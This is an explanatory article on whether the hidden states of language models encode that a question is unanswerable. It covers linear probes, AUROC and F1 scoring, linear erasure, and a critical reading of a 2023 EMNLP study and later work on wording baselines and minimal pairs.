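# Do the hidden states of overconfident language models encode that a question is unanswerable?

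## Hidden states, probes and unanswerable questions

A question is unanswerable when nobody could answer it correctly, as asked, from the information available. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, often answer such questions anyway, fluently and with no sign of doubt. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) includes an example that shows how this can happen. A passage on American conservation law mentions the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the passage doesn't name the treaty.

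Suppose a model replies "the Bald Eagle Protection Act". The mistake is understandable, because the phrase is the name of a piece of legislation and appears a few words from the date. The crowdworker who wrote the question had marked that phrase as the tempting wrong answer. The model should have abstained. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of when models decline to answer, counts three kinds of reply as abstentions, namely "I don't know", expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out a problem in the question. The reply about bald eagles is none of these, so it is an overconfident answer, meaning a substantive reply given without reservation when the model should have abstained.

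Nothing in the wording of that reply marks it as a guess, but researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt. Since 2023, several groups have trained small classifiers on those numbers to predict whether a question has an answer. Such a classifier might flag the whale question as unanswerable even as the model answers it. Whether this would show that the model knew the question was unanswerable depends on what the numbers are, what the classifier does with them, and why the question has no answer.

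### From a prompt to hidden states

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position. An attention module brings in information from other positions, and then a small network called an MLP transforms each position on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the step like this, leaving out a rescaling operation:

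h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so information from early layers can remain at the end even if no later step uses it.

A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers, before the model generates any output.

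Most researchers take the hidden state from one position, at or near the end of the prompt. In the usual chat model, attention runs only backwards, so the state at a token can't draw on later tokens. If the passage about whales comes before the question, the states over the passage would be the same if the question were "What did the 1937 treaty prohibit?", which the passage does answer. Those states therefore cannot encode whether the question is answerable. The model has processed the whole prompt only at the end, and it computes the first token of its reply from that position.

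*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) uses the hidden states at the tokens just after the user's text. Chat models wrap each request in a fixed template, and the template's closing tokens follow the question. The paper chooses these tokens because they are the same for every prompt, so any difference between two states there must come from the earlier text. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses the last prompt token, in a single pass without generating a reply. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) instead used the first generated token.

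That last phrase can mean the state used to predict the first token of the reply, which in the usual chat model is the state at the last prompt token. It can also mean the state one step later, after the model has processed that first token as input. The later state already contains the start of the reply, so a classifier trained on it could do well just by detecting that the model has begun to write "unanswerable", which is already visible in the output.

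The layer is a separate choice. Some researchers fix it beforehand, often at the last layer, and others try every layer and compare.

### A linear probe by hand

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. The linear version goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and for a yes-or-no property it has the form

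p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state and w is a vector of weights of the same length. To compute w·h, we multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results. Adding the single number b shifts the total, and the sigmoid then maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This value, p, is the probe's estimate of the probability that the question is unanswerable. The probe is called "linear" because the boundary where p equals 0.5 is a straight line if hidden states have two numbers and a flat surface if they have more.

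We can do the training by hand if each state has only two numbers. Suppose the state for "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" is (2, 1), with label 1 for unanswerable, and the state for "What did the 1937 treaty prohibit?" is (1, 2), with label 0. Training starts with w = (0, 0) and b = 0. Both questions get p = 0.5, so the errors, p minus the label, are −0.5 and +0.5. The standard training rule multiplies each state by its error, adds the results, and moves w in the opposite direction. The sum is −0.5 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 2) = (−0.5, 0.5), so a step size of 2 gives w = (1, −1). b stays at 0 because the errors sum to zero.

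After one step, the first question has w·h = 2 − 1 = 1, which gives p = 0.73, and the second has w·h = 1 − 2 = −1, which gives p = 0.27. The two questions are now on opposite sides of the boundary, and w points from the answerable state towards the unanswerable one.

Training a real probe repeats this step many times over hundreds or thousands of labelled questions, and adjusts thousands of weights instead of two. With 4,096 weights and the constant b, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 states, even labels from a coin toss, barring coincidences among the states. A perfect score on the training questions is therefore not evidence that the states encode the labels, so researchers report scores on questions not used in training.

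### Scoring a probe: AUROC and F1

Suppose a probe scores eight new questions. The four unanswerable ones get 0.90, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.40, and the four answerable ones get 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn unanswerable question scores higher than a randomly drawn answerable one. There are 16 such pairs here. The probe ranks 14 correctly and gets two wrong, because the unanswerable questions at 0.45 and 0.40 score below the answerable one at 0.60. The AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the probe ranks the questions backwards. AUROC is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of unanswerable questions a probe catches against the share of answerable ones it flags by mistake, as the threshold for flagging moves.

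F1 requires a fixed threshold. At 0.5, the probe flags three questions and is right about two, so its precision is 2/3. It catches two of the four unanswerable questions, so its recall is 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.57. At 0.35, the probe flags five questions, four of them correctly. Precision rises to 0.8, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.89, although the probe and its ranking of the questions have not changed. If a probe's F1 drops sharply on a new set of questions, the cause may be only a badly placed threshold.

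F1 also depends on the mix of questions. A rule that flags every question as unanswerable gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the questions are unanswerable and 0.18 if one in ten is. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because ties count as half. An F1 in the 0.60s on a balanced test is therefore unimpressive. Some researchers compute F1 for each of the two classes and report the average, called macro-average F1. Papers on question answering also use "F1" for the word overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer.

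### Grounds of unanswerability

Questions labeled "unanswerable" have little in common apart from the response they call for. Kamiński and colleagues call the reason a question has no answer its "ground of unanswerability". They distinguish three grounds: information missing from the passage, information missing from the question, and matters that nobody knows. A false premise is a fourth ground.

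| Ground | Example | What a helpful reply would do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the passage | "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" | Point out the gap, or look in another document |
| Missing from the question | "Pens cost 2 dollars each. How much did Ana pay for hers?" | Ask how many pens she bought |
| False premise | "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" | Correct the premise: she won two |
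| Unknown to anyone | "Did we invent math or discover it?" | Explain that the matter is unsettled |

The categories of unanswerable questions overlap. One question in Rajpurkar and colleagues is about the battle after which Union forces left Jacksonville for good, but according to the passage they returned and held the city for the rest of the war. The answer is missing from the passage, and the question's premise is also false. In the last row of the table, researchers group together unsolved problems, future events, philosophical puzzles and matters of taste. Some of these questions will become answerable, such as a question about next year's election.

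A fifth case should be kept separate from unanswerability. Some questions have an answer that the particular model doesn't know, such as the name of a village schoolteacher in 1911, which may be recorded only in a parish archive. The model should abstain here too, and the judging instructions in *AbstentionBench* group unknown answers with answers outside the model's knowledge. But unlike unanswerability, which depends on the question and the information supplied with it, ignorance depends on the model, so one model may easily answer a question that another can't. To label ignorance, a researcher has to test the model or make an assumption about what it knows. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) assumes that a model trained on Wikipedia plausibly has the knowledge to answer questions that Wikipedia can settle. The paper labels these questions answerable even if the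 model can't answer them.

Conversely, the whale treaty did have a name, and a model trained on enough text may have learned it. The question is unanswerable only from the passage, so the prompt must clearly restrict the model to the passage. Otherwise a model that correctly names the treaty from memory will count as having failed.

### Three meanings of "encode"

Researchers who write that a model encodes unanswerability can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

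The most modest claim is that a classifier can read unanswerability from the hidden states. This is almost certainly true if the classifier can be arbitrarily powerful, because the model's states across the prompt contain both the passage and the question, and the classifier could do the reading comprehension itself. The claim becomes informative when the probe is restricted to a weighted sum of one state. A weighted sum cannot compare a question with a passage, so if it separates the two classes, the model's own layers have probably made the comparison. Alternatively, the probe may be relying on the wording of the questions. For example, "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" is an unanswerable question from Rajpurkar and colleagues, and if "never" is rare in the answerable questions, a probe can score well by detecting that word. To support the claim, a probe must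 therefore perform well on new questions, and clearly better than a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. A poor score does not refute the claim because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the information may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to extract.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information in its computation. High probe scores cannot establish this, because a state can contain information that no later layer uses. Kamiński and colleagues therefore describe their probe results as "decoding claims, not causal ones". Evidence of use comes from changing the states and observing the effect on the output. In the two-number example, a researcher can subtract each state's component along w, which is (w·h / w·w) × w. Both (2, 1) and (1, 2) then become (1.5, 1.5), and the probe gives 0.5 for each. In a state with thousands of numbers, the subtraction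 would leave almost everything else intact. The researcher could then run the rest of the model from the altered state and check whether it still abstains where it did before.

Barez and colleagues note that if the replies stay the same, the model may have used a second copy of the information stored elsewhere. Another test is to add a multiple of w and see whether the model starts to abstain. If it does, w can cause abstention, but it might do so by making the model more likely to refuse requests in general, regardless of whether the question has an answer.

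The third claim is that the model knows the question is unanswerable. There is no agreed test for this. If knowledge is just a reliable internal state that guides behaviour, little more is needed than good evidence that the model uses that state. On a more demanding view, the information has to be available for more than one purpose. The model would have to abstain under different wordings of the same question, say what is missing when asked, and request it when someone can supply it. It would also have to distinguish a question with no answer from one it finds hard. Testing for these abilities requires evidence about behaviour across many situations, which a probe score on a single state cannot provide. By this stricter standard, the reply "the Bald Eagle Protection Act" counts against the model's knowing, however high the probe's score was when the model answered.

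## The 2023 experiment that found the signal

In December 2023, at the natural language processing conference EMNLP, Slobodkin and colleagues presented evidence that language models encode that a question is unanswerable even when they answer it. They changed the prompt, searched the replies that scored just below the model's answer, trained a probe, and then erased the signal it detected. Later researchers have reused much of this design, so its weaknesses matter beyond the three models originally tested.

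### Models, questions and scoring

The three models were Flan-T5-xxl, with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Flan-UL2, with 20 billion, and OPT-IML, with 30 billion. All three had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on existing datasets rewritten as instructions in ordinary language (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*). OPT-IML is the usual kind of transformer, in which attention runs only backwards. The Flan models each have an encoder, which processes the whole prompt with attention running in both directions, and a decoder, which then writes the reply, beginning from a fixed start symbol.

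The questions came from three datasets, each of which pairs a question with a passage:

- SQuAD 2.0 is the dataset by Rajpurkar and colleagues that contains the whale-treaty question.
- Natural Questions, or NQ, consists of queries that people typed into Google. For the answerable items, Slobodkin and colleagues used the paragraph that annotators had marked as containing the answer. For the unanswerable ones, they used whichever other paragraph of the same article was closest in meaning to the query.
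- MuSiQue contains questions that take several steps, such as "Who is the current mayor of the birthplace of John May?" In the unanswerable items, the paragraph for at least one step is missing, and a similar paragraph takes its place.

The ground of unanswerability is therefore the same throughout, namely information missing from the passage.

A reply counted as an abstention if it matched one of twelve set phrases, such as "unanswerable", "N/A" or "I don't know". Any other reply counted as an attempt to answer, correct or not. The main score was F1 with "unanswerable" as the positive class, scaled from 0 to 100.

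F1 depends on the mix of questions, so each test set needs its own baseline, the F1 of a rule that replies "unanswerable" to everything. The rule's recall is 1, and its precision is the share of unanswerable questions. On NQ that share is 7,719 out of 11,208, or 0.689, so the baseline F1 is 2 × 0.689 / 1.689, or 81.6 on the 100-point scale. The paper doesn't report this baseline, but its class counts are enough to calculate it.

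| Test set | Answerable | Unanswerable | F1 of always replying "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 5,928 | 5,945 | 66.7 |
| NQ | 3,489 | 7,719 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 1,950 | 1,316 | 57.4 |

### Telling the model that it may abstain

The regular prompt asked the model to answer the question and gave no other option. A second version added a hint: "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'." For MuSiQue, the hint was to reply "N/A" if there was no correct answer. The table gives F1 without and with the hint, for prompts with no worked examples.

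| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | NQ | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl | 37.3 → 91.5 | 5.7 → 85.6 | 8.2 → 74.7 |
| Flan-UL2 | 46.3 → 92.3 | 13.8 → 83.9 | 6.8 → 67.3 |
| OPT-IML | 43.9 → 85.4 | 21.8 → 85.3 | 17.1 → 54.1 |

One added sentence raised Flan-T5's score on NQ by 80 points. The models had not simply started to abstain on everything, although their hinted scores on NQ are only 2 to 4 points above the yardstick. With the hint, Flan-T5 still gave exactly the reference answer to 56.3% of the answerable NQ questions, down from 65.5%. Its F1 of 85.6 also means it abstained on at least 75% of the unanswerable ones. OPT-IML did fail on MuSiQue, where its hinted score of 54.1 is below the yardstick. Across all models and datasets, the hint lowered exact match on answerable questions by an average of 4.9 points, a relative drop of about 7%.

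Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect if one of them was unanswerable, but an explicit instruction usually worked better. On MuSiQue, Flan-T5 scored 74.2 with the hint only in the instructions and 51.3 with only an unanswerable example. Two answerable examples and no hint could lower performance, as when OPT-IML's F1 on SQuAD fell from 43.9 with no examples to 10.0 with two.

Part of the gain may come from a response to the hint that the Flan models learned in training. *Instruction Finetuning for Leaderboard Generation from Empirical AI Research* (2024) reprints the templates that present SQuAD 2.0 in the FLAN 2022 collection, the instruction data used to train the Flan models. One template includes the sentence "If it cannot be answered, return 'unanswerable'", which is almost identical to the hint. The exact wording seems to matter. When the prompt instead told Flan-T5 to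 reply "IDK" if it didn't know, exact match on a small SQuAD development set was 60.5, compared with 85.0 for the "unanswerable" hint.

As a rough comparison, Wei and colleagues' 137-billion-parameter model scored about 41 on SQuAD 2.0 by word overlap when they left reading comprehension out of the tuning data. Flan-T5 with the hint scored 89.6, though the models and prompts differ in other ways too. OPT-IML may have had similar training. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, found SQuAD in almost all the task collections they pooled, although they held some datasets out of training. Familiarity with SQuAD can't fully explain the gains on NQ, because Slobodkin and colleagues created the unanswerable NQ pairs themselves.

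With the hint, the models can often tell the two kinds of question apart. They may not do so under the regular prompt, because the hint itself could cause them to check whether the passage contains an answer. The evidence about overconfident answers therefore has to come from the regular prompt.

### Abstentions among the runner-up replies

A model writes its reply one token at a time. Beam search keeps several partial replies going at once. At each step it extends all of them, calculates the probability of each extended version, and keeps the k most probable. The user normally sees only the most probable final reply. Slobodkin and colleagues also checked the other k − 1, and if any of them was an abstention, they replaced the top reply with "unanswerable". They call this beam relaxation.

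As k rose from 1 to 7, more unanswerable questions had an abstention somewhere among the candidates, while the top reply barely changed. Some increase is inevitable, because a longer list has more chances to include an abstention. But with three candidates, the replacement rule lowered Flan-UL2's exact match on answerable SQuAD questions only from 79.4 to 77.4, and the largest loss in any setting was about 8 points. If "unanswerable" were a runner-up for every question, the rule would have overwritten most of the correct answers, so the runner-up replies must contain information about whether the question has an answer.

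The size of the benefit is less certain. The paper reports that relaxation raised Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD from 50.1 to 65.4 with three candidates. But a table elsewhere in the paper lists relaxed search's exact match as 60.9 on all questions and 87.1 on answerable ones. Those scores imply that the model abstained on about 35% of the unanswerable questions, which would limit F1 to at most 52.

### The probe

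For each model and dataset, the researchers took 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from the training set. They ran the model on each question, recorded the last-layer hidden state at the first generated token, and trained a linear probe of the kind described in the previous section. They then tested the probe on the full test set. For comparison, they trained another probe on the first layer, which they call a "non-contextual" embedding, meaning a vector that represents a token without information from the surrounding text.

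| F1 with the regular prompt | SQuAD 2.0 | NQ | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl, last layer | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Flan-UL2, last layer | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| OPT-IML, last layer | 82.8 | 85.5 | 75.5 |
| Best first-layer probe | 48.4 | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| Always "unanswerable" | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

The first layer is too weak a comparison. Every first-layer score is below the yardstick, and a coin toss would get about 50 on SQuAD, 58 on NQ and 45 on MuSiQue. The first layer's vector is non-contextual, so it contains no information about the question's wording or its answerability. Beating it shows only that the last layer contains some information about the prompt, which could concern the wording rather than answerability.

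The probes score 16 to 24 points above the yardstick on SQuAD and 18 to 21 above it on MuSiQue, but only 4 to 6 above it on NQ. It is hard to judge the NQ probes from F1 alone. Flan-T5's 86.1 could come from a probe that catches 76% of the unanswerable questions and never flags an answerable one, or from a probe that catches every unanswerable question but also flags 71% of the answerable ones. AUROC would help to distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't report it.

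The first-layer scores also make it unclear which state the probe read. The Flan decoders predict the first token of every reply from the same start symbol. A non-contextual vector for that symbol would be identical for every prompt, so the probe would give every question the same label and its F1 on SQuAD would be either 0 or 66.7. Flan-T5's first-layer score was 40.1, so either the "first layer" already contained some context or the probe read the later of the two states distinguished in the previous section. That later state contains the start of the reply, which could reveal that the model is abstaining.

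Adding the hint made little difference to most probes. On SQuAD, for example, the score of the Flan-T5 probe went from 89.9 to 89.4. Flan-T5 itself, when prompted with the hint, had an F1 of 91.5 on the same dataset. For the Flan models, then, the probe detected unanswerable questions about as well as the model's own responses did when the prompt included the hint.

### The questions the model answered

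The claim about overconfidence depends on how well the probe detects unanswerable questions that the model answered instead of abstaining. If the probe mainly caught questions on which the model abstained, it would reveal little that the output didn't already show. The paper and its appendices don't report the probe's score with the abstentions removed, but the published numbers limit how low that score could be.

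NQ is the simplest case because Flan-T5 almost never abstained there under the regular prompt. The model's F1 of 5.7 means it abstained on about 3% of the unanswerable questions. The probe's F1 of 86.1 means the probe caught at least 76% of them. Even if the probe caught every question on which the model abstained, the model had answered at least 95% of the unanswerable questions the probe caught. The probe's overall score is therefore almost entirely a score on overconfident cases, although its lead over the yardstick is small.

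SQuAD provides stronger evidence. Flan-T5 abstained on 23% to 26% of its unanswerable questions. This range follows from the model's F1 of 37.3 and its exact match of 88.0 on answerable questions, which limits how often it can have abstained wrongly. In the worst case for the claim, the probe caught every unanswerable question that Flan-T5 abstained on. Excluding those questions, the probe's F1 would still be at least 85.9, compared with about 60 for labeling every question unanswerable. The same calculation for MuSiQue gives at least 75.6 for the probe and about 56 for labeling every question unanswerable.

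The probe worked on questions that the model answered overconfidently, but this doesn't show what the probe was detecting. It may have relied on the wording of the questions.

### One step from the output

The probe may also have detected that the model came close to answering "unanswerable". A transformer scores each possible next token by rescaling the last-layer state and taking its dot product with that token's vector. The token with the highest score is the most probable. A linear probe also takes the dot product of the state with a vector, so training could find a vector close to the one for the first token of "unanswerable".

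Suppose that, for the whale question, the token that starts "Bald Eagle" scores 7.1 and the one that starts "unanswerable" scores 6.8. For an answerable question, the correct answer scores 9 and "unanswerable" scores 1. The model answers both questions. A probe that reads only the score for "unanswerable" would separate them easily, but it would be detecting only that "unanswerable" was the model's second choice for the whale question.

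The beam results suggest that this happens at least sometimes. The signal would still be real, since the model has to process the passage and the question before it can score "unanswerable" higher for one kind of question than for the other. But the output probabilities might then contain most of what the probe detects. Probes on middle layers would be further from the output, but the experiment tested only the first and last layers.

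The same doubt applies to the paper's plots of the hidden states. The plots use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most, without using the labels. The last-layer states form visible groups when plotted along the top three directions. The unanswerable questions that the model answered lie between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it declined to answer. Slobodkin and colleagues suggest that this position reflects uncertainty in the model.

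The separation of the abstentions is unsurprising, because they tend to begin with the same few tokens, so the last-layer states that produce them should be similar. The gap between answerable questions and overconfidently answered ones is more interesting, because the model gave a substantive reply to both. But we would also expect the overconfidently answered questions to fall between the other two groups if "unanswerable" were almost as likely as the reply the model gave, and the plots include no measure of how much the groups overlap.

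### Testing the probe on another dataset

The researchers also tested each probe on the two datasets it had not been trained on. The F1 scores fell but stayed well above those of the first-layer probes, so the researchers concluded that the probes largely identify an abstract property rather than shallow features of one dataset.

The result counts against the simplest alternative, that each probe learns only the quirks of its own dataset. But it is weaker than it sounds, because a probe can beat the first-layer baseline and still do worse than a rule that labels every question unanswerable. The share of unanswerable questions also changes from 50% in training to 69% on the NQ test set and 40% on MuSiQue, which shifts F1 even if the probe ranks questions equally well. And since the unanswerable questions in all three datasets are unanswerable for the same reason, the test can't show whether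 the signal extends to false premises or unsolved problems.

### How linear erasure works

Slobodkin and colleagues used erasure to test whether the model uses the information that the probe detects. Erasure alters the hidden states so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen property. Their method comes from *LEACE* (2023), which proves that a linear classifier can achieve no lower loss than a constant guess exactly when the classes have the same average state. This holds for the usual training losses, including the one for logistic probes. Erasing answerability therefore only requires making the average state of the unanswerable questions equal to that of the answerable ones.

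Many edits would achieve this, and the method picks the one that changes the states least, measured by the average squared distance they move. It first rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, a step called whitening. It then finds the part of each state that lies along the difference between the classes, converts that part back to the original scale, and subtracts it. With two classes, the formula reduces to

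r(x) = x − [δ·Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / δ·Σ⁻¹δ] δ

Here x is a hidden state and μ is the average of all the states. The vector δ is the mean-difference direction, which is the average state for unanswerable questions minus the average for answerable ones. The covariance matrix Σ measures how much each pair of entries varies together. Every state moves only along δ, and the fraction in brackets determines how far.

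Suppose the unanswerable states are (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the answerable ones are (1, 1) and (3, 3). The class averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so δ is (2, 0). The formula lowers the first number by 1 in each unanswerable state and raises it by 1 in each answerable state. Both classes become (2, 1) and (4, 3), so they are indistinguishable, and the average squared change is 1. The simplest fix, setting the first number to its overall average of 3 in every state, would also make the class averages equal, but it would remove all variation in the first number, and the average squared change would be 2.

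Equalizing the averages doesn't remove every trace of the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an informative AUROC. If a score is 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four unanswerable questions and 0 for every answerable one, both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.75. A nonlinear classifier may also recover the property. Researchers estimate the averages from a sample, so the averages are exactly equal for that sample but only roughly equal for new questions.

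### What happened after erasure

Slobodkin and colleagues ran this test only on Flan-UL2 and SQuAD. They fitted the erasure to the model's last-layer states on training questions with the regular prompt, then applied it to the test questions only at the first step of generation. With three-candidate beam search, the model's F1 for recognising unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Together with the exact-match scores, this implies that the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained fell from about a third to less than a fifth.

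The erasure therefore changed the model's behaviour, but it also lowered exact match from 87.1 to 82.0 on answerable questions, where the model shouldn't abstain anyway. The paper doesn't report the effect of erasing an unrelated direction, so we can't tell how much of the fall in abstention comes from general disruption. The 87.1 is also uncertain, because an appendix gives 79.4 for what appears to be the same model, dataset and number of candidates without erasure.

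The choice of layer further limits the conclusion. In a transformer, the last-layer state at one position affects only the choice of the next token, because later positions draw on the layers below it. Erasing a direction there can directly change only the scores for the first token of the reply. If that direction overlaps with the vector for the first token of "unanswerable", we should expect fewer abstentions. The drop could therefore mean either that the model had used a general representation of answerability or that the edit had merely made one word less likely.

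Erasure made Flan-UL2 abstain less often, so its effect on abstention comes from unanswerable questions on which the model already abstained, not from the overconfident answers in the paper's title. The relevant test for those answers would be to strengthen the signal and see whether the model starts to abstain. Lavi and colleagues later did this by adding a direction to the hidden states.

Slobodkin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied few models and datasets, and Kamiński and colleagues have since probed newer models. The 2023 study did not establish how the encoding depends on model size, and it included only questions that come with a passage. Slobodkin and colleagues also did not compare their methods with one another. Because the probe and the erasure are both linear, they describe their results as a lower bound on how well unanswerability can be identified. That is reasonable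 if the models also store the information nonlinearly. But the scores could overstate how much the states encode about answerability if the probes partly relied on differences in wording between answerable and unanswerable questions.

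## Choosing questions whose wording does not reveal the label

The SelfAware dataset includes the unanswerable question "Did we invent math or discover it?" Its answerable questions come from collections of factual questions, so a typical one might be "In which year did Newton publish the *Principia*?" We can sort these two correctly without knowing any mathematics or anything about Newton, because one sounds like philosophy and the other like trivia. A probe could do the same, in which case its score would show only that hidden states encode a question's genre.

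A wording baseline, a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt, measures how much the wording reveals the label. The simplest version, a bag of words, counts how often each word occurs and ignores their order. A common refinement, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that occur in few of the texts. Researchers train a logistic classifier on these numbers, just as they train a linear probe on hidden states.

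### Where the two classes come from

Wording reveals the label most when the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, as they do in SelfAware and KUQ. SelfAware's unanswerable questions include philosophical puzzles, matters of taste and topics without scientific consensus. KUQ's include questions about future events, unsolved problems, controversies and counterfactuals. Kamiński and colleagues point out that both datasets combine answerable questions from existing factual collections with unanswerable questions written separately. As a result, a question like "Who will be the richest person in 2060?" reveals its label through the word "will" or the year.

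CREPE avoids this problem because all its questions come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators marked the questions that rest on a false premise, about a quarter of the total. "Why do we use only 10% of our brains?" would be one of these, but its wording is so similar to "Why do we yawn?" that telling them apart takes some knowledge of the brain.

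In SQuAD 2.0, the answerable and unanswerable questions are about the same Wikipedia passages, but crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable ones later and tried to make them look answerable. For example, one passage says that Norman architecture came after Anglo-Saxon and before Early Gothic. The unanswerable question is "What architecture type came after Early Gothic?", which looks answerable because it reuses the passage's words. But people who write many such questions may fall into habits, such as adding "never", as in the earlier question about pharmacy functions.

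In the versions of NQ and MuSiQue that Slobodkin and colleagues adapted, whether a question is answerable depends on the passage paired with it. One unanswerable NQ item pairs the query "when did the nba add the three point line ?" with a paragraph about a soccer league that also used a three-point line. The wording of NQ questions should reveal little, because both classes consist of ordinary Google queries. The passage might reveal more, because if the annotated answers tend to come from the opening paragraphs of articles, a classifier could do well just by recognising those paragraphs.

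SUM and UMWP contain math problems. In SUM, each answerable problem has an unanswerable version that differs by a minimal edit. "Pens cost 2 dollars each and Ana buys 3. How much does she pay?" becomes unanswerable if "some" replaces "3". Two items that differ only in the detail that decides answerability form a minimal pair. Kamiński and colleagues also built their MuSiQue set from minimal pairs. Each question appears in both classes, and only the replaced paragraph differs.

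| Dataset | How the two classes differ | AUROC from wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | Different sources and genres | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| KUQ | Different sources and genres | 0.94 |
| CREPE | Same forum, but some premises are false | 0.59 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Same passages, but crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions later | At most 0.56 |
| NQ, adapted | Similar queries with different paragraphs | Not reported |
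| MuSiQue, as minimal pairs | Same question, one paragraph replaced | 0.48 |
| UMWP | Math problems with and without an answer | At most 0.56 |
| SUM | Same problem with a minimal edit | 0.24 |

The two upper limits follow from a comparison by Kamiński and colleagues, in which TF-IDF scored 44 to 72 points lower than the probe on the math and passage datasets. A probe can't score above 1, so TF-IDF can't have scored above 0.56.

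### SelfAware and CREPE compared

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware. Probes on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, and a bag-of-words classifier reached 0.87. The TF-IDF classifier of Kamiński and colleagues scored higher than the bag of words, at 0.94. Some of this difference may come from the amount of training data. Wagner sampled at most 300 questions per model and kept half for testing, while Kamiński and colleagues had 600 and trained on four fifths of them at a time.

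A wording baseline trained on a few hundred questions may understate how much the wording reveals about the label. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a paper about other kinds of classification, reports that a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text scored 0.84 with 500 labelled examples and 0.90 with about 5,000.

The wording of KUQ's questions reveals the label, as it does in SelfAware, so KUQ is not an independent check on SelfAware. A TF-IDF classifier trained on either dataset scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. A probe that works on both may have learned only to tell trivia questions from speculative ones.

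The wording of CREPE questions reveals much less about the label. Wagner sampled 500 questions with sound premises and 500 with false ones, none longer than 300 characters. A bag of words scored only 0.59, while trained probes scored 0.69 to 0.73 and the mean-difference direction scored 0.74 to 0.78. The hidden states therefore contain some information about false premises that a bag of words misses, but the signal is far weaker than the SelfAware results suggest.

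Wagner concludes that most of the separation on SelfAware is specific to that benchmark. The high wording baseline supports this, but the comparison with CREPE can't show how much of the drop comes from removing the wording cues, because CREPE's questions are also unanswerable for a different reason. A model can detect a false premise only if it has learned the relevant fact, and small models may often not have learned it. The annotators' judgments about what a question presupposes are also sometimes debatable, which lowers the best score any method could get.

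### Minimal pairs, and how a score can fall below chance

Minimal pairs address this problem in the data itself, because both questions in a pair have nearly the same topic, genre and phrasing. A classifier that can only use those features should score about 0.5. Yet on SUM, TF-IDF scored 0.24, so it ranked most pairs of questions backwards.

The likely cause is that minimal pairs were split between the training and test sets. Suppose that one pair contains the words "Ana" and "pens" and another contains "Tom" and "trains". The training set happens to include the answerable question about Ana and the unanswerable one about Tom, so the classifier learns to associate "Ana" and "pens" with answerable questions and "Tom" and "trains" with unanswerable ones. The test set includes the other question from each pair, which has the opposite label. The classifier therefore gives the answerable question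 about Tom a higher score for unanswerability than the unanswerable one about Ana, and its AUROC is 0.

Kamiński and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the questions into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. If the split ignores pairs, a test question's twin is in the training set about 80% of the time. They describe balancing the labels across the five parts but don't mention keeping twins together, and they don't explain the 0.24. The same thing should have happened on MuSiQue, where the score was 0.48. Perhaps the effect was weaker there because each prompt includes several paragraphs, so the words unique to one question matter less.

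A better test would put both members of a pair in the same part of the data split, and we would then expect the wording baseline to score about 0.5. But the probe was tested on the same split as the baseline, so if it had mainly encoded the topic, it too would have copied the twin's label and scored below chance. Its high scores on SUM and MuSiQue are therefore good evidence that it detects something other than topic.

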